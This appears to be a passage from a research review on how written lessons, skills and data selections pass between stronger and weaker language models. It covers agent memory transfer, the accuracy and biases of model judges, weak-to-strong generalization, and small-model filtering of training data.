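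The gains also reflect more than the written lessons, because the memory includes a running list of what the customer still needs, checks on whether each action succeeded, and rules for when to show a skill. In one comparison on the shop tasks, the complete system scored 83.6% and a version without the skills scored 82.0%. In the transfer test, 28 of the 114 shop tasks had already been used to build or screen the memory. Still, the result shows that a weaker agent's failures can help a much stronger one if a competent curator works out what went wrong.

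### Whose habits are in the notes?

The banking rules covered the same tasks that the reader then faced. Lessons from less similar tasks have to be more general, and they seem to help less. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents three notes per task, always from benchmarks other than the one being tested. They mostly used GPT-5-mini both to write the notes and to do the tasks, but they also tried notes from other models. The scores below are average success rates on single attempts across three benchmarks.

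| Notes given to GPT-5-mini | Note-writer's own unaided score | GPT-5-mini's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 0.515 |
| From DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 | 0.518 |
| From Qwen3-Coder | 0.402 | 0.528 |
| From GPT-5-mini itself | 0.515 | 0.543 |

On average, the weaker models' notes helped GPT-5-mini a little, and notes from Qwen3-Coder, the weakest of the three models, helped more than DeepSeek's. But on two of the benchmarks, at least one of the other models beat GPT-5-mini when both worked unaided. GPT-5-mini was clearly stronger than both only on SWE-bench Verified, and there the other models' notes lowered its score from 0.623 to 0.617 with DeepSeek's and 0.607 with Qwen3-Coder's. Its own notes raised it to 0.633. The drops equal about two and five attempts in 300, so they are only weak evidence that a stronger agent gets less from weaker agents' notes.

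Kim and colleagues asked GPT-5 to classify cases where notes had turned a failure into a success. Most of the help came from working habits, such as inspecting the code before editing it, running a quick test, and keeping to the required output format. Specific algorithms accounted for only 5.5%. The small gains may not be simply because a strong agent already has such habits, since GPT-5-mini's own notes contained the same kind of advice and helped more. Kim and colleagues suggest that notes also carry biases specific to the model that wrote them.

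*MemCollab* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests that suggestion more directly, though mostly in the opposite direction, from strong to weak. Chang and colleagues gave small models notes based on Qwen2.5-32B's attempts at mathematics and programming problems. Averaged over four benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B scored 57.1% with no notes, 59.8% with notes from its own attempts and 55.0% with notes from the larger model's. Llama-3-8B scored 41.7%, 45.6% and 36.3% in the same conditions. Both small models therefore did worse with the larger model's notes than with none. According to Chang and colleagues, such notes mix knowledge about the task with the preferred strategies and shortcuts of the model that solved it. A shortcut that saves the large model time may skip a step that the small one needs.

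The copying experiments in *MemCollab* show that a strong model's notes can hurt a weak one, but they don't test whether a weak model's notes can hurt a strong one. The banking study found that they needn't, perhaps because a rule that reproduces verified actions leaves little room for the weak model's habits. *Skill Transfer* (2026) offers one remedy for the problem of strong models' notes hurting weak ones. Its method runs a strong and a weak agent on the same tasks and uses the differences between their trajectories to rewrite the strong agent's skill for the weak one.

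The remedy in *MemCollab* can also help a stronger model. It compares two models' attempts at the same problem and records what the better attempt did right and the other did wrong, in the form "enforce this; avoid that", so a weak agent's mistakes are useful mainly as a contrast with a better solution. Qwen2.5-32B averaged 79.6% with notes from comparing its attempts with the 7B model's, 75.6% with ordinary notes from its own attempts, and 70.8% with no notes. But comparing two of its own attempts already gave 77.4%, so the weaker model's attempts added about two points at most, and less than one when the partner was Llama-3-8B.

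A weaker agent's lessons may lose more value because it did different work from the stronger agent than because it was weaker. *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that must recognise when a question has no answer. In its experiments with two large models of similar strength, memory often carried over more easily between the models than between datasets.

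### Advice is different from training labels

Researchers had already shown that a strong model can learn from a weaker one before agent libraries became common. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a small model as a stand-in for the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a larger model on those labels and measured its progress as

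PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the fraction of the gap between the teacher's score and the ceiling that the student closes. The ceiling is the larger model's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 0.5.

The stronger students almost always surpassed their weaker teachers. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 had labelled its training data. Students usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap when predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, and close to none of it on chess puzzles with the weakest teachers. The students also learned some of their teachers' errors. When a student was much stronger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it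 fitted the faulty labels more closely. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. Adding a training term that favoured the student's own confident answers raised the recovery on language tasks to nearly 80%.

Later work with written memory has produced a similar result. The Recuris memory raised the mid-sized model it came from to 81.4% on the shop tasks, while Opus 5 reached 87.9% with the same memory. But surpassing the teacher, the standard used in the 2023 experiments, means much less when the student is reading advice, because a stronger student can do it even when the advice hurts. The spreadsheet skill from Qwen3.5-9B's attempts lowered GPT-5.4's score by two points, to about 35%, which was still far above Qwen's own 14%.

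The two methods also pass on different things. Burns and colleagues expected weak labels to work because the strong model already had most of the relevant knowledge and needed only a signal about which task to perform. But Sonnet could not work out a bank's rules by being more intelligent. A weaker agent that has found the right rule, or received it in a correction, can give a stronger agent a fact it lacks.

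Reading also leaves the executor free to reject advice, at least in principle, whereas training on a label pushes the weights towards reproducing it. How free the executor is depends partly on the prompt. The banking agent had to follow any verified rule it retrieved or explain why the rule didn't apply, while the spreadsheet agent could ignore its skill and still did worse. Burns and colleagues tested a case between reading and training by putting five examples with the weak model's labels into the strong model's prompt. The largest models did about as well as, or better than, models trained on weak labels in the ordinary way. But they did worse than with correctly labelled examples, so the weak model's mistakes affected them even without changing their weights.

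## Can a model tell a useful lesson from one that only reads well?

A strong model can pick up mistakes just by reading them, so a curator has to keep bad lessons out of the library. The curator usually has to judge a lesson before any executor has tried it, by comparing the wording with what it knows about the task.

Huang and colleagues tested this kind of judgement on the skills from their main experiment, whose effects they had already measured. They showed GPT-5.4 two skills that different models had written from the same executor's attempts, along with a one-sentence description of the task domain, and asked which skill would produce better performance. GPT-5.4 had to choose one, and its answer for each pair was the majority of nine votes. In all 151 pairs, the two skills' measured effects differed by more than half a point.

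GPT-5.4 picked the better skill in 46.4% of the pairs, about the rate expected from random guessing. When the true difference was five points or more, it was right only 15.8% of the time.

Some of the overall failure comes from noise in the answer key, since nobody knows which skill is better when their scores differ by barely half a point. But this kind of noise pulls a judge's score towards 50%, so it can't explain a score as low as 15.8%.

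The 15.8% accuracy on large-gap pairs rests on few cases. The number of pairs roughly matches what the published gains would produce for three of the five domains (ALFWorld, SpreadsheetBench and SWE-bench). In those three, 19 pairs differ by more than five points, 17 of them on spreadsheets, so 15.8% would be 3 out of 19. Random guessing would get three or fewer right about once in 450 tries if the pairs were independent, but they aren't, because each skill appears in several pairs. The result is decent evidence that GPT-5.4 misjudges spreadsheet skills, but weak evidence about anything else.

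### Why the judge did worse than guessing

GPT-5.4 was wrong about which skill was better in 16 of 19 cases, while random guessing would be wrong about half the time. It must have been responding to something in the text that correlated with poor results. Huang and colleagues think it chose fluent general advice over concrete remedies.

The two spreadsheet skills with which GPT-5.4 did best and worst fit this pattern. Besides its warning about uncalculated formulas, Flash-Lite's skill includes instructions to find columns by searching for their headers and to delete rows from the bottom up so that the remaining row numbers don't shift. GPT-5.4's skill recommends choosing the simplest suitable method and editing "minimally and safely". In a pair from ALFWorld, the better skill's advice is to open closed containers and look inside, while the worse one's is to find the current bottleneck and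 work backward from success. The general advice is all true, but it does little, perhaps because an agent able to attempt the task probably knows most of it already.

Huang and colleagues rewrote one spreadsheet skill as a numbered list, a bulleted list, a checklist and plain paragraphs, and found no detectable difference for any of six executors. A judge that rewards tidy formatting is therefore rewarding something that had no measurable effect in this test.

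GPT-5.4 had the best unaided spreadsheet score of all the executors, so weakness at the task can't explain the failure. Judging a lesson seems to require predicting which mistakes another agent will make without it and whether the lesson will prevent them. GPT-5.4 had little information for making these predictions, because the prompt didn't name the executor or include any of its attempts. A curator in actual use at least reads the trajectory, so it may do better than this test suggests.

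### Criteria taken from measured results

Huang and colleagues then tried to repair the judge. GPT-5.4 compared the better and worse skills in 17 pairs with large gaps and listed what set the better ones apart, and they merged its observations into seven criteria. For each criterion, they measured how often the more useful skill of a pair came out ahead. They kept three:

- The skill explains why agents fail, not just that they fail (ahead in 65.5% of pairs).
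- It gives specific steps that refer to the objects and tools of the domain (66.0%).
- It forbids particular harmful actions (64.6%).

Two other criteria, one about how tools really behave and one about edge cases, fell just below the cutoff, at about 63% each. A criterion about when to change strategy reached only 47.5%.

When GPT-5.4 scored the same 151 pairs on the three criteria, its accuracy rose to 73.8%, and it was right on most of the large-gap pairs too.

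The criteria came from pairs in the same experiment, so this was not a clean test. Even if all 17 source pairs were among the 151 and the guided judge got every one right, it would still have been right on about 94 of the other 134, or 70%, so the source pairs can't account for most of the improvement. But many of the other pairs contain the same skills in different pairings, and the choice of three criteria out of seven also used measured results. Huang and colleagues report no judging test on new skills or a new domain, where accuracy would probably be lower than 73.8%.

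Using the criteria to write new skills is a better test. Huang and colleagues added them to the writer's instructions and compared the results with those from the plain instructions. For a third version of the instructions, they asked GPT-5.4 what makes a good skill, without showing it any skills or results. It listed clarity, completeness, conciseness, logical structure, formatting, neutral tone and generality. The skills written from the plain instructions have the same scores as GPT-5.4 mini's in the main experiment, so mini was presumably the writer throughout.

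| Tasks | Executor | Score with plain skill | Change with generic criteria | Change with measured criteria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld | GPT-5.4 | 75.12 | −0.99 | +1.00 |
| ALFWorld | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.31 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.5-35B | 53.73 | −0.23 | +0.38 |
| SpreadsheetBench | GPT-5.4 | 46.17 | −6.00 | +2.33 |
| SpreadsheetBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.17 | +1.16 | +3.58 |
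| SpreadsheetBench | Qwen3.5-35B | 29.33 | +2.16 | +3.69 |
| SWE-bench | GPT-5.4 | 69.72 | −1.08 | +0.38 |
| SWE-bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.33 | +1.63 | +1.25 |
| SWE-bench | Qwen3.5-35B | 55.00 | −1.49 | +0.87 |

The measured criteria raised scores in all nine cells, by 1.55 points on average, while the generic criteria lowered scores by 0.59 points on average. That loss comes entirely from one cell, GPT-5.4 on spreadsheets, where the score fell six points. Without that cell, the generic criteria's average effect is almost exactly zero, so the evidence against them is weaker than it first appears. The measured criteria helped more consistently, but their gains were larger on spreadsheets (3.2 points) than elsewhere (0.7 points).

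The criteria may have partly offset a flaw in the original instructions, which asked for high-level, domain-general patterns without error messages or API calls. A writer that followed those instructions closely would tend to produce general advice, which helps least.

Better criteria also didn't make up for the choice of writer. GPT-5.4 reached 48.50% on spreadsheets with the improved skill, compared with 51.83% with Flash-Lite's plain one. Some harm also remained, as Qwen3.5-35B scored three points below its no-memory baseline on ALFWorld even with its improved skill.

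### A small model that recognises good skills

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SkillEval*, got much better predictions from a much smaller model, by reading its internal activity instead of asking for its opinion. They fed skills to Qwen3.5-9B and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. For each of six properties, such as technical detail or coverage of failures, they collected pairs of skills that were strong and weak in that property. They subtracted the weak skill's activations from the strong one's and averaged the differences, after removing the effect of a confounding factor. This gives a direction b for the property. A new skill d then gets the score

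s(d) = h(d) · b

where h(d) is the vector of its activations. The further the skill lies in the direction of the strong examples, the higher its score.

Han and colleagues compared the scores with how much skills changed a GPT-5.5 agent's pass rate. For five of the properties, the scores each had a correlation of about 0.78 with that change, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Even a Llama model with three billion parameters produced scores broadly similar to Qwen's. So Qwen3.5-9B may still hold the information needed to recognise a good skill, even though it couldn't follow the SkillLens writing format.

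The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Han and colleagues included skills with deliberate weaknesses, whereas Huang and colleagues compared capable models' serious attempts, which are harder to tell apart. The correlations for the five properties are also nearly identical, from 0.779 to 0.787, although the properties are supposed to differ, so each score may mostly separate the good group from the bad one.

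Reading a lesson's text also can't fully predict how useful it will be. One spreadsheet skill, with its wording unchanged, did almost nothing for some tasks and helped a great deal on others, with a gap of up to 66.7 points. Each condition had only three runs, so two runs can produce a gap that large. Still, a lesson's usefulness depends on what the executor is about to do, which the curator may not know yet.

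### Judging work that the judge could not do

Most research on models as judges tests them on answers that are either right or wrong, where a judge's ability matters a great deal. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had eleven models compare their own answers with those of seven others, in pairs where exactly one answer was correct. The correlation between how well a model solved the tasks and how well it judged them was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.71 for factual questions and 0.90 for code. Part of this correlation is built into the design, because a judge that always chose its own answer would be right whenever that answer was the correct one, so better solvers would score higher as judges even if they never compared the answers.

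*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem because its judges mostly compared other models' answers. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions and graded the models' responses, and the study added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions. It measured how well the judges agreed with the human graders using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. When choosing between a right and a wrong answer, GPT-4o reached 0.78 on questions it could answer itself and 0.30 on questions it couldn't. Phi-4, a smaller model, fell from 0.67 to −0.08, so its verdicts on questions it couldn't answer were no better than chance.

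Giving the judges an expert's answer recovered most of the lost agreement. On the questions they had failed, agreement reached 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for Phi-4. With an expert's answer, Qwen2.5-7B, a far smaller model, could judge better than GPT-4o did without one. The verified corrections in the banking study gave Mistral the same kind of help. But the reference has to be correct. In a separate comparison across five judges, on questions GPT-4o could answer, agreement was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a subtly wrong one. A curator that trusts a mistaken verdict on an attempt might likewise do worse than one with no verdict.

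Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Multiplying two factors together, for example, is much faster than finding them. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined when this helps weak judges by having 15 models mark one another's answers as correct or incorrect, without a reference. Even weak judges reliably recognised correct answers to easy problems, but on problems of medium difficulty, accuracy rose steadily with the judge's own ability. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B was nearly as useful as GPT-4o for filtering answers when the problems were very easy or very hard, or when a strong model had written the answers. However, neither judge improved the results much in those cases.

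The errors on hard problems matter most for a weak curator. Judges often solved the problem themselves and compared the results. If their own solution was wrong, they could reject a correct answer because it didn't match. Zhou and colleagues found this kind of mistake in 39.1% of wrongful rejections on the hard problems.

Strong models' wrong answers were also harder to catch. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Llama-3.1-8B tended to contradict itself, while Qwen3-32B built a consistent argument on an early mistake. A weak curator reading a strong agent's trajectories may therefore drop sound methods it can't reproduce and keep well-argued mistakes. However, these results are about judging answers, not lessons, and GPT-5.4's failure on spreadsheets shows that a model able to do a task may still misjudge advice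 about it.

### Text that resembles the judge's own

A curator might also favour lessons that sound like its own writing. Chen and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-72B's mathematics answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still preferred its own 86% of the time. But such cases were rare. When it chose its own answer in pairs where only one answer was right, that choice was correct about 97% of the time.

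Much of models' apparent preference for their own answers may come from uncertainty. A model that gets a question wrong is also likely to judge answers to it badly, whoever wrote them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduces four earlier studies and compares each judge's choices on pairs that include its own answer with its choices on pairs that don't. Uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the results lost statistical significance.

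The remaining bias seems to have more than one source. Researchers often measure familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a text is easy for the model to predict. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a study of judges comparing answers in different languages, perplexity correlated only weakly with preference, at around −0.3 to −0.4. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that self-preference on coding tasks persisted even among the outputs most familiar to the judge, and was particularly strong when the judge recognised its own work. A label alone can also shift a score. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judges gave their own selections an average of 5.16 when the work was labelled as theirs and 4.60 when it was labelled as another model's. If a library records which model wrote each skill, hiding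 that from the curator might be wise.

A preference for the style of OpenAI models could explain part of GPT-5.4's failure with skills. Of the 19 large-gap pairs in the reconstruction above, 14 compare a skill by an OpenAI model with one by a Google or Qwen model, and the OpenAI skill was worse in 11 of them. A judge that favoured its own family's style would get those 11 wrong. Huang and colleagues don't report the votes for each pair, so we can't tell from their result whether GPT-5.4 preferred general advice or familiar prose. These may even be the same preference if GPT models tend to write general advice.

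Weaker judges are probably easier to sway by style. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured judges' bias towards answers with meaningless padding. Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.547, and the much stronger MiniMax models scored about 0.13. Swapping the order of the answers changed Qwen3-1.7B's verdict 32% of the time and the MiniMax models' verdicts 12% to 15% of the time.

### A blind spot in numbers

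Average accuracy can hide the errors that matter most to a strong executor. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A curator reads 100 candidate lessons, of which 40 are useful and 60 harmful. It keeps 80% of the useful ones and 20% of the harmful ones:

kept = 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 60 = 32 + 12 = 44

Of the 44 lessons in the library, 32 are useful, or 73%.

Now suppose that 10 of the 40 useful lessons rely on methods the curator can't follow, and it keeps only 20% of those. It treats everything else as before:

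kept = 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 24 + 2 + 12 = 38

The library now has 26 useful lessons out of 38, or 68%, so somebody who inspects it would find only a slightly worse mix. The share of correct decisions also falls only a little, from 80% to 74%. But the library keeps just two of the ten advanced lessons, down from eight. This might barely affect a weak executor, which may not be able to follow those methods anyway, but a strong executor loses the lessons that a weak curator was least able to supply in the first place.

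More votes from the same curator wouldn't help much. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time on one benchmark with a single vote and 48.2% with five. Different models also make many of the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The usual formula for the number of independent votes that n correlated votes are worth is

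n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of ρ = 0.21, ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. A panel can average out one curator's unusual preferences, but if no member can follow the method a lesson describes, the panel will probably reject the lesson with great confidence.

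## Why do small filters improve the training data of larger models?

Small models have chosen training text for much larger ones for years, mostly with good results. Developers start from web crawls of trillions of tokens, which would be too expensive to score with a large model, so they use a small quality classifier instead. The good results need to be reconciled with the concern that a panel of weak judges may reject an advanced lesson.

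### Copying a large model's scores

The best-documented filter of this kind produced FineWeb-Edu, an open collection of educational web pages. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how the team made it from FineWeb, a cleaned crawl of 15 trillion tokens:

1. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a large model, read 460,000 randomly chosen pages and gave each a score from 0 to 5 for educational value.
2. An embedding model of about 110 million parameters turned each page into a list of numbers that represents its content.
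3. The team fitted a linear regression, a weighted sum of those numbers, to reproduce the large model's scores on 410,000 of the pages.
4. They checked it on the other 50,000. With a cut-off of 3, its F1 score was 82%. F1 penalises both missed pages and wrongly admitted ones, and here Llama's scores counted as the right answers.
5. The small model scored all of FineWeb, and the team dropped every page with a rounded score below 3. About 1.3 trillion tokens remained, or 9%.

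Scoring the whole collection took 6,000 hours on H100 GPUs. The team then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu and compared it with one trained on the same amount of unfiltered FineWeb. Training on FineWeb-Edu raised the score from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

The filter was small, but its standard came from a 70-billion-parameter model, far larger than the model trained on the filtered text. The result therefore shows that a small model can apply a strong model's standard to a huge amount of text with little compute, but not that the small model could have set that standard itself.

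### Counting words

*DataComp-LM* (DCLM, 2024) got even better results from a cruder filter. Its classifier uses fastText, a method that represents a page by its words and short word sequences and ignores how the page fits together. DCLM trained it to separate about 200,000 good documents from the same number of random web pages. The good documents were synthetic instructions and answers from the OpenHermes 2.5 dataset, plus popular posts from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that the positive examples are therefore mostly in a question-and-answer style, not the style of encyclopedias or books.

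The team trained billion-parameter models on the output of several filters. Each score below is an average over 22 tasks, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Filter | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Rule-based cleaning only | 27.5 |
| Linear classifier on page embeddings | 27.2 |
| A language model asked whether the page is helpful | 28.6 |
| Perplexity under a 154-million-parameter model | 29.0 |
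| fastText, trained on the question-and-answer examples | 30.2 |

The word-based filter worked better than filtering by a language model's judgments, and a classifier on embeddings did slightly worse than no classifier. The choice of examples of good text also mattered a lot. Seven-billion-parameter models scored 41.0 when fastText used the question-and-answer examples and 35.7 when it used Wikipedia. Keeping the top 10% of pages worked better than keeping 15% or 20%.

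In DCLM's own comparison, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on 280 billion tokens scored 50.8% on MMLU with DCLM's data and 37.3% with FineWeb-Edu. But *SmolLM2* (2025) reports that when models were trained on 350 billion tokens of each dataset, FineWeb-Edu did better on MMLU and ARC, while DCLM did better on two tests of common sense. A mix of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM kept most of both advantages. These results make it hard to argue that either filter finds the best pages in general.

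Developers still use both the FineWeb-Edu classifier and DCLM's fastText filter. *EngGPT2* (2026) includes FineWeb-Edu in its training data. *IMU-1* (2026) runs the FineWeb-Edu classifier over pages that DCLM's filter has already accepted, with a cut-off of 2.75 in the first stage of training and 3.2 in the second. The fastText method needs less compute, which suits developers without a large cluster. According to *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025), fastText can score 15 trillion tokens in 1,000 hours on a machine with 80 CPUs and no GPU.

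### What the score measures

The usual explanation is that these classifiers find web pages that resemble the good examples. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that this is only partly right. Their analysis covers classifiers that learn to separate a good set from an ordinary one, as DCLM's does. An ideal classifier of this type gives a document x the score

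s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_ord(x))

where p_good(x) is the probability of x in the good set and p_ord(x) its probability in the ordinary set. If r is the ratio p_good / p_ord, the score equals r / (1 + r), so it rises whenever r does. The classifier ranks documents by how much more common they are in the good set than in the ordinary one. How common they are in the good set doesn't settle the matter.

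Here is a toy case with three types of document:

| Type | Share of good set | Share of ordinary set | Ratio | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General articles | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.2 | 0.55 |
| Casual forum posts | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.38 |
| Worked explanations | 0.10 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.91 |

General articles are typical of the good set, but the filter ranks worked explanations far higher because they are so rare in the ordinary set. If the ordinary set has a million documents, a filter that keeps the top 1% keeps only the 10,000 worked explanations. Keeping the top 10% adds 90,000 general articles, and keeping the top 51% drops only the forum posts. No cut-off reproduces the good set's mix of 60%, 30% and 10%.

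The top 1% would contain nothing like the other 90% of the good set, so a model trained on it should predict that set badly. Nait Saada and colleagues found this in practice when they filtered RedPajama-V2, a large web collection, using five different good sets, and trained 350-million-parameter models on the results. Tighter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier part of ARC. But on four of the good sets, the models' loss (a measure of how badly they predict text) fell at first and then rose as the filter tightened. For two of these, OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, loss was higher with the tightest filters than with no filtering.

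The models improved on the test but got worse at predicting the text meant to define quality. To find out why, Nait Saada and colleagues split that text, KnowledgePile, into ten parts by classifier score. Tighter filtering steadily improved predictions on the top-scoring part and made them much worse on the bottom one. The top part was also closer to the test questions, and fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on it improved ARC-Easy accuracy, while fine-tuning on all of KnowledgePile did not. KnowledgePile also contains weak material, much of it similar to ordinary web text, and the ratio gives low scores to that material and everything like it.

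Importance sampling, which draws web documents so that their mix resembles the good set's (60, 30 and 10 in the toy case), doesn't get this benefit. With OpenOrca as the good set, a model trained on its selection predicted OpenOrca better than one trained on the classifier's selection, but had lower test accuracy. Importance sampling did help when the good set was ARC-Easy itself, where the goal is to match the good set closely.

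In one experiment, training on filtered data worked better than training on the good set itself. Nait Saada and colleagues used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the web collection, which gave them a good set large enough to train on without repeats. They then used this set as the reference for a second filter and kept the top 1%. A model trained on the new good set reached 50.1% accuracy, and one trained on the filtered data reached 53.8%. The gain is less surprising given that the good set was itself web data, selected much less tightly than the top 1%. A comparison with the top 1% under the original OpenOrca filter would show how much the second round added.

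DCLM also tested adding sources that people had curated, such as Wikipedia, books and research papers. This raised the score of C4, a lightly filtered web collection, from 23.7 to 25.9, but lowered the score of DCLM's filtered data from 31.1 to 29.9.

Nait Saada and colleagues also doubt that the classifier's score measures quality. If it did, they argue, training on cleaner text should help a model even with dirtier text, because clean text is easier to learn from. This mostly held when they dirtied the data themselves by shuffling the words in some of the documents, but not when the classifier ranked the text. They conclude that filters are mainly useful for removing bad data in bulk, and they advise against searching for a tiny, ideal subset. That advice seems somewhat inconsistent with their own accuracy results, which often kept improving down to very small selections. The ratio is a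 more solid finding, and it helps explain why small filters work. A classifier can estimate how much more often certain words appear in one set of documents than in another without understanding the documents.

### Weak models that choose the hard examples

Choosing instruction data looks more like a curator's job. After pretraining, developers train a model further on pairs of instructions and responses, and a few thousand well-chosen pairs can work as well as the full set. In two 2024 studies, a weak model picked the pairs for a stronger one. The weak models didn't supply any of the answers, unlike the weak teachers in weak-to-strong generalization.

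Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Superfiltering*, used GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, to choose data for LLaMA2 models with 7 and 13 billion. For an instruction x and a response y, they computed

IFD(x, y) = PPL(y | x) / PPL(y)

where PPL(y) is the perplexity of the response alone and PPL(y | x) its perplexity after the instruction. IFD stands for instruction-following difficulty. If reading the instruction cuts the perplexity of the response from 20 to 8, the IFD is 0.4 and the pair is easy. If it only cuts it to 18, the IFD is 0.9 and the pair is hard. Li and colleagues kept the hardest pairs with an IFD below 1. Above 1, the instruction makes the response harder to predict, which probably means that the two don't belong together.

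The experiment used Alpaca, a set of 52,000 machine-written pairs of instructions and responses. GPT-4 compared answers from LLaMA2-7B trained on each selection with answers from the same model trained on the full set. A score of 1 means the two tied overall, and a higher score means the model trained on the selection did better.

| How the data was chosen | Top 5% | Top 10% | Top 15% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
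| At random | 0.936 | 0.968 | 0.977 |
| GPT-2, by perplexity | 0.261 | 0.569 | 0.610 |
| GPT-2, by IFD | 1.133 | 1.101 | 1.193 |
| LLaMA2-7B itself, by IFD | 1.303 | 1.330 | 1.294 |

LLaMA2-7B did better when trained on the examples GPT-2 selected than on the full dataset. GPT-2 took 8 minutes to make its selections, while LLaMA2-7B took 161. LLaMA2-7B's own selections were better, and GPT-2's achieved between 37% and 68% of their improvement over random selection. People also preferred the model trained on GPT-2's 5% of the data to the one trained on all of it, with 50 wins, 32 losses and 18 ties. On a better dataset, with responses written by GPT-4, the margin was only 49 to 46.

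The second row of the table may be the most instructive for curators, because it shows that the same small model, used with a worse measure, selected data that was far worse than random. IFD computed with GPT-2 also did better than ChatGPT's ratings of each pair, which recalls the finding that a small model's internal activity can predict a skill's value well. A weak model seems most useful when curators take a well-chosen measurement from it rather than ask it to rate the data.

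Mekala, Nguyen and Shang (2024), in *Smaller Language Models are capable of selecting Instruction-Tuning Training Data*, measured difficulty by how late a model learns an example. They trained the small model on the whole dataset for several passes and computed

LP(1) = (P₀ − P₁) / (P₀ − Pₙ)

where P₀ is the example's perplexity before training, P₁ its perplexity after the first pass and Pₙ its perplexity at the end. An example that goes from 30 to 12 to 10 has an LP of 0.9 and is easy, since the model learned nearly all of it at once. One that goes from 30 to 20 to 10 has an LP of 0.5. Mekala and colleagues kept the examples with the lowest values, drawing from every topic so that the selection stayed varied.

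When a 350-million-parameter model chose data this way for a 13-billion-parameter model, the larger model's win rate was on average 1.4 points lower than when it chose its own data. The gap closed once the smaller model had 2.7 billion parameters. In one case, Llama-2 13B did 4 points better when trained on the 10% of the data that Llama-2 7B selected than on the 10% it selected itself.

### Do small and large models agree on the hardest examples?

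Both 2024 studies depend on the same examples being difficult for the small model and the large one. The two models' difficulty rankings agree quite well. On three datasets, the rank correlation between GPT-2's IFD scores and LLaMA2-7B's was between 0.68 and 0.80, where 1 means an identical order.

The two models' rankings agree much less about the hardest pairs, which are the ones that get used. When each model's scores were used to select the hardest 5%, only 24% to 42% of the selections matched. Some decline is unavoidable because imperfectly matched rankings overlap less in a smaller slice. But if the scores followed a bell curve, correlations this high would give an overlap of roughly 40% to 50%, so something else must also reduce agreement among the hardest pairs. Part of the reason may be the cut-off at 1, since a pair that scores 0.99 with one model and 1.01 with the other is a top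 choice under the first and rejected under the second.

Mekala and colleagues saw the overlap shrink in the same way and recommend using a larger model to choose small selections. They also read 250 examples from the hardest 1% of Alpaca, as ranked by Llama-2 7B, and found that 2.4% were faulty, compared with the 0.47% that a human clean-up had removed from the whole dataset. Some examples therefore look hard only because they are faulty, and the model choosing the data has to distinguish them from valid hard examples.

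Later work supports the method but doesn't show that weak models choose data as well as strong ones. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Biomedical Named Entity Recognition* (2025) adapts Superfiltering to newer models, using Qwen3-0.6B to choose training data for Qwen3-8B. *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026) treats Superfiltering as a strong baseline, although a method that uses training gradients gave more consistent gains. In *Follow the Features* (2026), a filter with 270 million parameters kept much of the benefit of one with 12 billion, but that test selected only 100 examples.

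*InstructDiff* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) selects training data by comparing a model's uncertainty about each example before and after a little training. On mathematics, a seven-billion-parameter model averaged 25.8 when trained on a random tenth of the data, 28.4 on a tenth chosen by a 0.5-billion-parameter model, and 31.6 on a tenth chosen by a model its own size. The smaller chooser therefore achieved about 45% of the larger one's gain over random selection, which is within the range of the Superfiltering results. Its selection also beat training on all the data, which gave 27.1.

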